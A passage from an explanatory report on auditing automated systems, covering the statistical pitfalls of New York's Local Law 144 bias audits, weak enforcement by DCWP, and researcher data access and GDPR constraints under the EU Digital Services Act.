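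Dividing by the highest rate makes the problem worse, because the highest of many noisy rates is usually too high. If all 168 candidates had the same 50% chance of an above-median score, at least one of the 14 groups would have an observed rate of 75% or more about 82% of the time. A group at exactly 50% would then have an impact ratio of 0.67 or less. Comparing each group with the overall average, as Cherian and Candès do in their simultaneous bounds, avoids most of this distortion.

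The rule lets auditors leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but precision depends on the number of people in the group, not their share. In the illustration with 168 candidates, a group of four is 2.4% of the data, so the auditor has to include it. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, even though its selection rate would have a margin of error of only about two percentage points. The summary must still give the excluded group's size and rate, so a reader could work out the ratio.

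An employer may use test data instead of real records if the records are insufficient for a "statistically significant" audit. DCWP has not set a requirement for statistical significance, so the auditor decides what is sufficient.

### Enforcement in New York

A bad audit result has no direct consequences under Local Law 144. DCWP doesn't require employers to stop using a tool that appears to disadvantage a group, although anti-discrimination laws still apply. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), penalties for breaking Local Law 144 start at $500.

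The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review of DCWP's enforcement found it "ineffective". The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations at 32 companies, where DCWP had found one. These numbers measure whether employers followed the procedure, and an employer could comply fully and still use a tool that harms applicants.

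### Risk reports under the Digital Services Act

The DSA's strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so these duties don't apply to a writing assistant that one company offers its staff. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) counts 28 services above the threshold. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being, and independent auditors check their compliance.

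A company could assess such a risk by estimating its system's effect on well-being at each age, with a uniform confidence band. The published reports don't do this. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, note that the documents don't address whether companies are keeping users safe. Google, for example, added unhealthy relationships with chatbots to its list of risks. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear whether these were all of the AI-generated videos on the platform. The audits can still be tough. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, after the site again refused to introduce site-wide age checks, but an auditor can reach that conclusion without estimating the site's effect on minors.

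Chatbots have only recently come under these duties. In a notice of 31 August 2026, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission lists ChatGPT as a very large online search engine that must comply by January 2027. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation rests on the 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function. It argues that the ordinary chat function may count as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess, but whether it does is unsettled. This matters to researchers who want OpenAI's data on loneliness, because people mostly use the chat function to confide.

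### What researchers can request

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data. One covers what is publicly accessible on a service. The other, Article 40(4), lets "vetted" researchers request non-public data. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) gives exposure logs as an example of such data. The detailed rules for the second route entered into force on 29 October 2025, according to the Bulgarian regulator CRC in *Technical conditions and procedures under which providers of very large online platforms*.

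On paper, those rules cover most of what an effect audit needs. The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples of data that researchers can request:

- **Exposure:** the content that each individual user has seen.
- **Adjustment covariates:** profiles, past engagement, and the data that the service uses to personalise recommendations and target advertisements.
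- **Outcomes:** comments and other engagement on the service.
- **Experiments:** the results of A/B tests, in which a company compares versions of a feature, usually on randomly chosen users.

The regulation also requires companies to supply documentation such as changelogs, which would help an auditor find out when a model changed. Companies may not restrict the researchers' analytical tools unless the conditions of access explicitly allow such restrictions, so a company generally couldn't forbid cross-fitting or a bootstrap.

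However, researchers can obtain only data that exist. If they ask for the inputs to past ad auctions, which Gordon and colleagues lacked, a company could legitimately reply that it has no such records. Researchers also cannot use these rules to make a company run a new experiment.

Companies may also contest what "data" means. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that the law leaves the term undefined and that platforms narrow it to aggregated, predefined datasets. Aggregates would rule out a doubly robust analysis, which needs each person's covariates and outcome, but they could be enough for a randomised experiment. An auditor can calculate every subgroup's effect and standard error from the number of people and the mean and variance of the outcome in each subgroup, with and without the feature. The auditor then needs only a critical value that covers all the subgroups.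 A/B results may therefore be the most useful item on the list, though companies choose what to test and may record only outcomes like clicks.

### Getting approval

Vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, and publish their results free of charge. According to European Commission (2025) guidance, they may study only systemic risks and the measures against them. A commercial audit firm would not qualify, and a study of whether an assistant makes people more productive would probably not be allowed.

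A national regulator has 80 working days to decide on an application. By Tech Policy Press's count, objections and mediation can extend this to as many as 175 working days, or nearly nine months. A company might replace its model more than once in that time.

Results so far are poor. A team that applied for TikTok data on the first possible day received a rejection in February 2026, which DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) recounts. The application failed on five of seven points, including proof of vetted status and of independence from commercial interests. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission (2026). In mid-September, Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS told a conference that they had not yet approved any, as Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports. (Vermeulen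 and Lemoine had written earlier that month that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access.)

AlgorithmWatch says it requested data on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stay to read the AI-written overviews. Even with these data, it could not estimate the overviews' effect without data on comparable searches where Google showed no overview.

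### Who holds the data

The table compares the data an effect audit needs with the data each law makes available. The last column applies only to the 28 designated services, and only if a regulator approves the request.

| Data | Who usually holds them | Local Law 144 | DSA, vetted researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who used or saw the system, and when | Operator or employer | Only applicants whom the tool assessed | Yes |
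| Adjustment covariates | Operator or employer | No | Yes, if the operator has them |
| How the operator chose whom to expose | Operator, if it kept records | No | Yes, if records exist |
| Outcomes on the service | Operator | Selections or scores | Yes |
| Outcomes elsewhere, such as loneliness or job performance | Users, employers, public bodies | No | No, unless the operator has them |
| Sex, ethnicity and other subgroup variables | Users, or whoever asked them | Sex and ethnicity, if applicants gave them | Yes, if the operator has them |
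| Experiments | Operator | No | Existing results |
| Model versions | Operator | Only the date the employer started using the tool | Changelogs and documentation |

Under Local Law 144, only the auditor works with the underlying records, and the public gets the totals. Under the DSA, the biggest gap is in data on outcomes. For example, a platform probably has no record of whether someone ate dinner alone, though it records how long that person talked to its chatbot.

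### Sensitive characteristics

An auditor can't estimate effects by ethnicity without knowing people's ethnicity. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the processing of such "special categories" of data, which also include health and religion. For vetted access, the delegated regulation largely resolves the conflict on the company's side, because it gives the company a legal basis for sharing sensitive data that an approved request covers. Researchers have to show a legal basis of their own and evidence that they have assessed the risks to privacy. (The EU's AI Act has separate rules on using sensitive data to detect bias.)

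This helps only if the company has the data. EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which the EU's data protection board adopted on 17 September, suggest data minimisation as one way to reduce systemic risks. They also advise platforms not to store a user's age or age range permanently after an age check if their only legal basis is the DSA's duty to protect minors. A platform that follows this advice and has no other reason to keep ages will protect its users' privacy but may be unable to show an auditor how it affects teenagers.

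New York relies on what applicants disclose, and DCWP forbids auditors to infer the rest. There is a good statistical reason for this ban. If guesses are wrong at random for 20% of the people assigned to each of two groups, a true gap of 10 percentage points shrinks to 6. But leaving out people who don't answer can also mislead. Suppose ten more members of the group with 8 selections among 40 applicants had withheld their ethnicity, and the tool had selected five of them. The group's real selection rate would be 13 in 50, or 26%, the highest of any group, and its impact ratio would be 1 instead of 0.80. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, by Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for an audit firm, includes data reliability and demographic inclusiveness among the main difficulties with these audits.

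Publishing results for tiny groups creates a privacy problem. If the published results show that none of four Native Hawaiian women scored above the median, anyone who knows that one of them applied learns that she did not. The 2% exemption does not prevent this, because the employer must still publish the group's size and rate.

It is safer to let the auditor analyse individual records without taking them away. The EU rules allow this through secure environments, from which a researcher could export only the curve and its band. If the company has no data on some characteristics or outcomes, the researcher could survey users and, with their consent, link their answers to the company's logs. Users who agree will differ from those who refuse, so the auditor would have to model the probability of agreeing, much as one models dropout in a trial.
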